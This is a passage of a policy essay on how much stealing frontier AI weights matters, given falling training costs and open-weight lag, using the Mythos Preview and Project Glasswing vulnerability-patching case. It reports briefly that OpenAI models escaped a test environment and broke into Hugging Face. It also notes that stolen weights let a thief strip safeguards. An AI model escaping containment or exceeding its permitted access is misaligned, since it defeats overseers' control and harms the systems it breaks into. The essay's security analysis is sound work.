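These factors measure computation, so a copy that is behind by a factor of 9.8 is not 9.8 times less capable. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch's index, whichever column is more accurate.

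In both columns, the stolen copy falls behind newer models faster than it becomes cheap to match. Falling behind lowers the copy's relative value, but it doesn't limit the harm from the theft before falling costs can spread the capability. The larger number therefore matters to a reseller, while a hospital with old software should care about the smaller one, which describes how quickly other people will be able to build a model that can also break into its network.

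The trends also share most of their causes, since *h* and *a* appear in both lines, and only the growth in spending separates them. If improving methods make a stolen model go out of date quickly, they will also help other people build its equal. If spending alone grew, while chips and methods stood still, a stolen copy would fall behind by 2.5× to 3.5× a year and would never get cheaper to match. Few others could build the thief's ageing model, so guarding the weights would limit access most in this case.

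The calculation uses the same *a* for leaders and followers, which may be wrong. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs, so their costs may fall faster than the leaders' methods improve. Suppose methods improve 3× a year at the frontier but followers' costs fall 20× a year before counting cheaper chips. With Epoch's figures for spending and chips, the stolen copy would fall behind by 16× a year while the reproduction cost fell by 30×, reversing the order of the two rates.

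### The shortest of three waits

Besides training an equal model or waiting for a free one, an actor may be able to buy access to the capability. That adds a third wait to the earlier formula for time gained:

time gained = the shortest of (the wait to train an equal model, the wait for a free one, the wait to buy adequate access)

Each wait starts on the day a usable leaked copy reaches the actor. The third wait is zero if a developer already sells the capability and allows the use, so someone who steals a model to translate documents may save money or gain privacy but gains no time. If developers block the use, the third wait may never end, and only the other two matter.

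This estimate of the training wait assumes that the stolen model would cost $1 billion to train today. The most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, so $1 billion leaves some room for failed runs and experiments. The estimate also allows three months for the training run itself, a reasonable figure that Epoch AI uses in *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

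The wait for an open-weight model to match a closed one is longer than the usual estimates of two to seven months suggest, because most of those estimates are retrospective. In Epoch AI's dated scores, OpenAI's o1 went seven months before an open-weight model outscored it, o3 nine months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro eight, and GPT-5.3 Codex just under six. Open-weight models came close to tying them sooner, and the margins of error often overlap, but six to nine months is a fair estimate for general ability.

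Forecasts can also overestimate this wait. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published in July 2026 by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), looked back and placed Kimi K3 about five months behind US models. It also extended the overall trend for Chinese models and projected that they would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Moonshot's own trend pointed to late December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matched it in early November, after seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on Raschka's index, against 323 for Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated about level with Mythos Preview. This comparison is approximate because it mixes two indexes.

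The table works through three cases for a use that developers block. Training waits assume that the reproduction cost falls 15× a year.

| | Criminal group with $1 million | Mid-sized state with $100 million | Leading rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait to train an equal model | 2.8 years | 13 months | A few months |
| Wait for a free equal | 6 to 9 months | 6 to 9 months | 6 to 9 months |
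| Wait to buy access | No end in sight | No end in sight | No end in sight |
| Time gained if a free equal comes | 6 to 9 months | 6 to 9 months | A few months |
| Time gained if none comes | 2.8 years | 13 months | A few months |

The criminal group depends almost entirely on others releasing models for free. It will have a free model long before it could train its own, so a theft gives it the capability only months sooner. In hacking, the gain may be closer to five months, the time Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match Claude Mythos 5 in the British tests. Without a free model, a theft would give the group the capability years sooner, probably more than 2.8 years once researchers' pay is counted.

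Even at the extreme rates, the group would get the free model before it could train its own. It would have to wait more than five years at 3.9× a year, or 1.8 years at the 60× that Scher calculated for MIRI, also counting cheaper chips.

For the state, the choice of rate matters more. It would wait nearly two years to train its own model at the 3.9× rate, but only nine months at the fastest rate, which is about as long as it would wait for a free model. A state that spent half its money on staff and experiments would wait another three months at the 15× rate. Companies that publish models do better than these figures imply, because they have experienced teams and start work before the leader releases anything. A state that wants only ordinary services can usually buy them at once, but it may still prefer a stolen copy if it fears a foreign government will cut off its access.

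The rival already has the money, so it waits roughly as long as it takes to copy the methods and finish a training run. Brundage observes that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main race to build language models. A rival with a nearly equal model gains close to nothing from stealing one that is already on sale. It would gain more from stealing an unreleased model that speeds up research, because an early gain in research can help produce later ones.

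### How many people get it

Time gained measures the effect on one actor, so to compare theft with falling cost, we also have to count the actors. Suppose 100 groups like the criminal one want the same blocked capability, and a free model that has it will appear in six months. Without that model, each group would have to wait 34 months to train its own.

| What happens | Groups that benefit | Months gained by each | Total group-months |
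|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the model and gives it to one group | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Someone steals the model and posts it online | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| A company publishes an equal model after six months | 100 | 28 | 2,800 |

By this count, the free release spreads the capability more than 400 times as much as the secret theft and nearly five times as much as the public leak. Falling cost is a large part of the reason, since it helps a company with less money than the leaders build the model it gives away, but the company's decision to publish matters just as much.

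The count measures access and gives every month and every group equal weight. One group that intends to attack immediately could do more damage than 99 that mostly want to experiment. A state that steals a model might have far more chips to run it on than all 100 groups combined. So people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about what to worry about.

### Three views of the same few months

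Those who think leaks matter little can point to how quickly free equivalents have arrived. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates from METR's data that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks. For tasks under eight hours, it says either kind is good enough. It also found that the gap was closing, because the length of task open-weight models can finish was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If a legal equivalent will be available within months, a developer that slows its own work to prevent theft may be giving up a lot for a short delay. Brundage makes the related point that companies are right to weigh the costs of security.

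Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds a reason not to fear the open models themselves. It predicts that the best closed models will stay about six months ahead, as they have for several years. If the closed models are safe and the open ones are dangerous, people using the closed models would have six months to prepare and would keep an advantage afterwards. The post is about AI systems that try to seize power, not about theft, but its argument implies that a leak of a closed model would take away part of those six months.

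On the opposing view, those months are valuable because there are so few of them. AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare, like the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe. An attacker who steals the model on release day has it when the fewest repairs are in place, and defenders may not know that their time to prepare has ended. A free release six months later does less extra harm if defenders have used the time well.

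*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and warns that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". The three cases support "years" only for an actor that can't afford to train a model and has no free model to wait for. For the major rivals the agenda is concerned with, a loss of a few months is more realistic, unless the stolen model greatly speeds up their research.

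One developer's safety framework seems to share that worry about research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework's recommended security levels, in which a higher number means stronger protection: level 2 for models that give some help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, level 3 for models that accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that can automate it. The framework recommends level 4 because a thief with enough computation could soon build something much more powerful. It goes no higher than level 3 for models that only accelerate research because it expects much of the acceleration to come from the systems a company builds around a model and less from the weights alone.

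Even a developer that accepts this argument may be unable to act on it. RAND's highest security level is meant to stop most operations by the most capable states. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, argues that companies will probably take longer to reach that level than to build models that need it.

A third group doubts that anyone can hold back either theft or falling costs for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner recommends making the most of what she calls adaptation buffers. The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner* describes these as the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability. She thinks society should use that time to prepare, because trying to stop the spread is less realistic and more authoritarian. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation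 to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that enforcing nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments could enforce it to some degree because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

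Chips are a partial equivalent for AI, and they provide the best objection to the third view. *The Closing Window* notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and that a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Governments could track those chips, cap the size of training runs and restrict research into more efficient methods, which in principle would slow the fall in reproduction cost. These measures would do almost nothing about a model that had already leaked, because a few chips are enough to run it and nobody has found a way to verify that every copy is gone. *The Closing Window* rates both the release of a dangerous model and further progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse. A country that loses track of its chips could recover, but with difficulty.

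If that is right, weights would need the most protection in a world where governments had stopped costs from falling, because a leak would undo what their controls had achieved. With costs falling as they do now, a leak makes the capability spread only a little sooner than it would have anyway.

The three views differ in which model and which thief they plan for, though they could all accept the same estimate of the lag. The first fits a typical model on public sale and a thief who could wait, while the second fits an exceptional model and a thief who will use it immediately. Toner and Bernardi are concerned with everyone else, who will get the capability later whether or not a thief gets it first. Their advice also depends partly on the second view, because defenders get the full benefit of an adaptation buffer only if nobody steals the model while they are preparing.

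### What would reverse the result

The result depends on a few companies continuing to release free models that follow closed ones within months. An end to open releases would change the result most, raising the criminal group's gain from a theft from 6–9 months to 2.8 years while leaving the rival's the same. Companies have changed their minds about publishing before. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that Alibaba was leaning towards closed models and that Meta had wavered, while Baidu had earlier moved towards open ones, citing DeepSeek's success.

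Governments could also force the change. In July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, dozens of companies urged the US government not to ban open-weight models. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta and eventually OpenAI, but not Anthropic, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). By September, Mozilla reported that the government had debated a ban and decided against it.

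A ban on publishing model weights would have a limited effect if only one country adopted it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would hardly delay the release of a free model that matched a stolen one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing and American ones continued, the wait would grow by about three months, which is the gap Raschka finds between the two countries' best open-weight models. Theft would do more than falling cost to spread a capability only if both countries' companies stopped. A sign of this would be several leading publishers announcing new models without releasing the weights, while Raschka's count of how many days open-weight models are behind keeps rising past nine months.

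Developers could also keep their best models to themselves. Claude Mythos Preview was available to Anthropic's employees from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, six weeks before the public announcement. Someone who stole it then would have had it for about six months before GLM-5.3 offered similar hacking ability, compared with four to five months for a theft in April. Longer secrecy would extend the thief's lead and also slow followers that train on the leaders' outputs.

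The analyst Scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty. The evidence was indirect, and one of the suspected models, Claude Fable 5.1, came out at the start of September. An essay in Lawfare argues more broadly that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally. Developers sometimes disclose when staff first used a model, so outsiders can watch for longer delays by comparing that date with the release date. If that interval grew from weeks to half a year, public measurements of the lag would badly understate what a thief could gain.

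A wider gap in computing power would have a more gradual effect. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho, who wrote the Epoch essay, guesses that the overall gap hasn't changed much so far, which would explain why the lag has stayed fairly steady. He expects export controls and enormous American data centres to keep the computing gap from narrowing much for two or three years, and perhaps to widen it. Smuggled chips, rented computers abroad and better Chinese chips would tend to narrow it.

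If the leaders' advantage over the companies that publish models grew from tenfold to thirtyfold while costs fell 15× a year, those companies would need about five more months to catch up, and everyone waiting for a free model would wait that much longer too. That would nearly double the value of a theft, but the delay would still be measured in months rather than years. To tell a lasting change from an ordinary gap between releases, one would want to see both the lag and the difference in training computation grow over several generations of models.

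AI that speeds up AI research could increase the effect of either theft or falling cost. If only the leaders had it, they would pull ahead and each theft would matter more. If free models were good enough to do the research, costs would fall faster for everybody and the training waits would shrink. Theft could also make costs fall faster. *The Closing Window* warns that a model able to automate research could drive rapid progress in methods just by running. A thief who used one and published the results would lower the reproduction cost for people without the stolen file.

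Diverging scores would be an early sign that the leaders were benefiting more. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's best scores were rising by 25 points a year on Epoch's scale, or 18 without Mythos Preview. Z.ai's were rising by 16, and OpenAI's and Moonshot's by about 14. On those figures, Anthropic was pulling away from its Chinese rivals, but OpenAI was improving no faster than they were. A trend that included several leaders and lasted a year would be much better evidence.

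The last possibility is a single advance that followers can't reproduce. Scaling01 expected something like this from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, predicting that much larger models would make talk of China catching up look foolish. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. Free models also caught up with April's jump in hacking ability within about five months.

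A better test is under way. GPT-6 Astra, available by September 2026, can take over AISI's Zero Energy network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro could not do. If no open-weight model can do it by June 2027, the lag will have passed nine months, longer than any other recent lag. Stealing GPT-6 Astra would then have been worth more than the usual lag implied, at least to someone attacking a well-defended network.

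## What is a delay of a few months worth?

Keeping a model secret for five months makes people safer in the long run only if they use the time to prepare, for example by repairing the software the model could attack. How much they get done depends on who has to do the work. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, companies that could fix their own software found and fixed flaws quickly. But by November, the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software had fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

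### Preparing for a capability that will spread

Toner argues that policies against misuse often aim at the wrong target. A government can monitor the frontier because only a few companies can afford to build the newest models. But if it wants to keep a fixed capability from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, it has to monitor more people every year as the cost falls. She compares this with a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but because soil contains a little uranium, they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land.

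She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare. To defend against hacking, governments could help the operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security, and software companies could build the best models into defensive tools before attackers have models as good. To defend against biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

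Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a capable model private for longer, or researchers can get better at forecasting what the next models will do, so that preparation starts sooner. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to doing so.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Their framework sorts measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, a developer's account checks might stop some people from attempting it, updated software might block it, and backups would get the hospital running again. A thief with the weights escapes the account checks, but updates and backups work just as well against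 a stolen model as against any other. The same is true of AI that learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to anything unusual, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends as a defense.

### The case for keeping dangerous models scarce

Toner was responding partly to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who made an unusually clear case for nonproliferation in 2025. They argue that AI may soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some terrorists would certainly try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. If so, it would be too dangerous for society to learn from attacks as they happen. They want governments and companies to track advanced chips, protect the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into the models themselves.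 These measures are aimed at terrorists and other malicious actors, and the three address the race between great powers separately.

Toner accepts the danger but thinks that permanent control would be both invasive and ineffective. Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that adaptation might fail too, and she admits it could. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or the operators of critical infrastructure might be very hard to change. A new technique could also suddenly make the models people already have much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any leak or release.

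The two sides disagree less about guarding weights than this suggests. Toner supports limited efforts to slow the spread, and says many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want only that, such as delaying open releases by a year or two or preventing China from stealing American models. Guarding weights is also one of the less invasive options, because it restricts what a company does with its own files, not what everyone else does with their computers. It can't keep a capability from the world forever if other developers publish equally good models, but it can protect the buffer until they do.

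However, the buffer in hacking is now short. Toner wrote that openly available models arrive "after a lag of months or years", and in the latest British tests the lag was about five months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws but too short to change how infrastructure operators across a country work.

### How big a jump was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap both in finding software flaws and in exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear leap only in exploitation.

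Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equally good because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

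The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch thinks Mythos's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter, which saves the people checking its reports a lot of time.

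If Epoch is right, the restriction withheld the more dangerous skill, which is writing working attacks. Attackers can't exploit a flaw without one. Defenders can repair the flaw either way, although a working attack helps them confirm that it is real.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, started with about 50 partners. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By the end of July, partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is the number of flaws found,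 not fixed, and companies often repair their own products without announcing it, so the total benefit is unknown.

Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the count as it stood in May.

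| Date | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed | Reported but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. The flaws were there before anyone reported them, so the growing backlog doesn't mean the software became less secure. But a thief with a copy of the model could probably have found many of the same flaws and exploited them before the maintainers fixed them.

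Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a bleaker count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 between September and November.

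KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the two counts measure different things. VulnCheck uses the status label on each flaw in Anthropic's public list. Anthropic's higher figure covers every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put that figure at 421 in early September, a rise of 208 in the two months when the labels showed 15. The labels were out of date, and repairs probably hadn't stalled. Both companies have an interest in the numbers, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model.

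The speed of fixing flaws depends mostly on how fast people can check reports and write fixes. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found by November. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write the fixes, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a stranger's report, and they fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 30 times the monthly rate for the open-source reports.

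Many of the unfixed reports may also not matter much. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers have fixed only an eighth of the reported flaws, but this makes the remaining danger look greater than it is.

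Even so, defenders have less time to work through the queue than they used to. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. From January 2027, the company will usually give developers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

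### A rough estimate

A simple formula gives an idea of what a delay is worth:

benefit of a delay = months gained × monthly fall in exposure

Exposure here means the damage attackers could do with the capability on the day they get it. Suppose it starts at 100 and the delay lasts five months.

| Who does the repairs | Monthly fall | Exposure when attackers get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 |
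| Maintainers with a long queue of reports | 2 | 90 |
| A company that quickly updates its own product | 15 | 25 |

The middle row is close to the pace in Anthropic's count, in which maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws about seven months after the project began. The 15 is only an illustration. If nobody makes repairs, the delay spares the people whom attackers would have hit during those five months but leaves everyone else as vulnerable as before.

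The benefit to open-source software was at most about 420 fixed flaws. Anthropic counted these in early September, soon after anyone could download GLM-5.3, the Chinese model with similar hacking ability.

Attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. At that rate, the 420 fixes would have stopped attackers from using about two flaws. Even two could matter a great deal, because one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations.

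VulnCheck treats the low share of flaws used by attackers, two of 420, as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. The share could also be low because the programme is working. Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw before the public hears of it, so attackers might have used more of the flaws if nobody had fixed them. We can't tell from the share which explanation is right.

The share could also rise as attackers get better models, because writing a working attack is hard and is the skill Mythos Preview improved at most.

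### Why biology needs a longer delay

A software company can use a delay of a few months to reduce its exposure a little every week, but much of the preparation for an engineered pandemic protects nobody until it is finished. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took more than twice as long as a five-month delay would allow.

Suppose a country needs four years to build vaccine factories and a system for detecting outbreaks early, and starts today. If an AI model that could help cause an outbreak becomes freely available in 12 months, the country will be poorly protected for the following 36 months. If a leak gives attackers the same ability five months sooner, that period grows to 41 months. The leak does harm, but the country would have been poorly protected for 36 of those months anyway. If the country hasn't started preparing, keeping the weights secret for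 another five months doesn't get the factories built any sooner.

Some measures on Toner's list, such as stockpiling masks and screening DNA orders, are quicker, and a government could make real progress on them within a short buffer. Better models might also help. Some people argue that defenders with the newest model can always protect against attacks designed with an older one, for instance by developing vaccines faster. Toner thinks this will work only in some cases, and even a good vaccine design still has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

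The case for nonproliferation is stronger in biology than in software because a single attack could do far more harm and the defenses take years to build. Nonproliferation may also be more feasible in biology, because developers seem better able to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the models they publish than to keep out hacking skills. If they all did so, guarding the few models that still had the knowledge could delay its spread by years, about as long as it takes to build the defenses.

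### Would an earlier release have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but that this would have sped up an existing trend rather than started a new kind of crisis. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

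Then there was a run of announcements, which people called Black October, about critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars, but that industry has such a long history of thefts that another is weak evidence about AI. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and no expert on security. He also doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes he expects the software industry to have to make.

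An attacker still has a lot to do after finding a flaw. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for example, works only if the attacker can get people to visit a particular web page. Difficulties like that may explain why GLM-5.3 didn't cause an immediate disaster.

But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April. By the time it came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. September may have been quiet because the model was never very dangerous, or because the delay gave defenders enough time. Black October is just as ambiguous, because flaws become public both when defenders find and fix them and when attackers use them.

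A better test would compare software whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview with similar software whose makers didn't. If attackers with models like GLM-5.3 succeed much more often against the second group, the head start was valuable. If they succeed about equally often, Lambert is probably right. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### When a leak or a release wastes the delay

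The harm a leak does to defenders depends on how many repairs they would have made between the leak and the day an equal model became freely available. Someone who stole Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, would have had it before nearly all of the roughly 420 open-source fixes. Someone who stole it on 22 May would have had it before 324 of them. A theft in late August would have made almost no difference to open-source software, because a similar model, GLM-5.3, was about to be available to everyone.

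The damage also depends on who gets the copy and whether defenders find out. If a government steals a model and uses it against a few targets, most other people still benefit from the delay, but if somebody posts the weights online, nearly everyone loses that benefit at once. A developer that discovers a theft can limit the damage by telling defenders, who could then hurry the most important repairs. If nobody tells them, defenders will keep working as though they still had months left.

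A planned open release can also waste the delay if it comes before defenders have finished their repairs. The clearest case would be a company publishing the world's best model at hacking, because defenders would have had no time to use anything as good. Meta did something similar in 2024 when it published Llama 3.1 405B, which was among the best models in general ability, but the release did little harm because models were much worse at hacking then.

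Publishers can avoid this by delaying a release, which a thief has no reason to do. At the pace Anthropic counted, about 300 open-source fixes could be made in the three months that Moonshot cited for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a real benefit, but most of the backlog would remain. A longer delay would help only if defenders could use a comparable model in the meantime and had enough people to act on what it found.

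An open release also helps defenders whom a restricted programme leaves out. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but accept that the model can help people secure their own systems. The maintainer of a small program outside Project Glasswing can now check the code with a model similar in ability to the restricted one. Attackers get the same model, so whether the release does more good than harm depends largely on whether the maintainer has time to write fixes and users install them.

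Anthropic has tried to get more of that benefit without publishing weights by giving approved security workers models with fewer safeguards. The Hacker News reports that in one test of simulated attacks, the most basic tier's safeguards still blocked 46 of 50 tasks, while the next tier's blocked none. Many defenders never need to stage a complete attack, so the basic tier may be enough for them. Those who do will need approval for the higher tier, whereas someone with stolen weights could remove the safeguards and start immediately.
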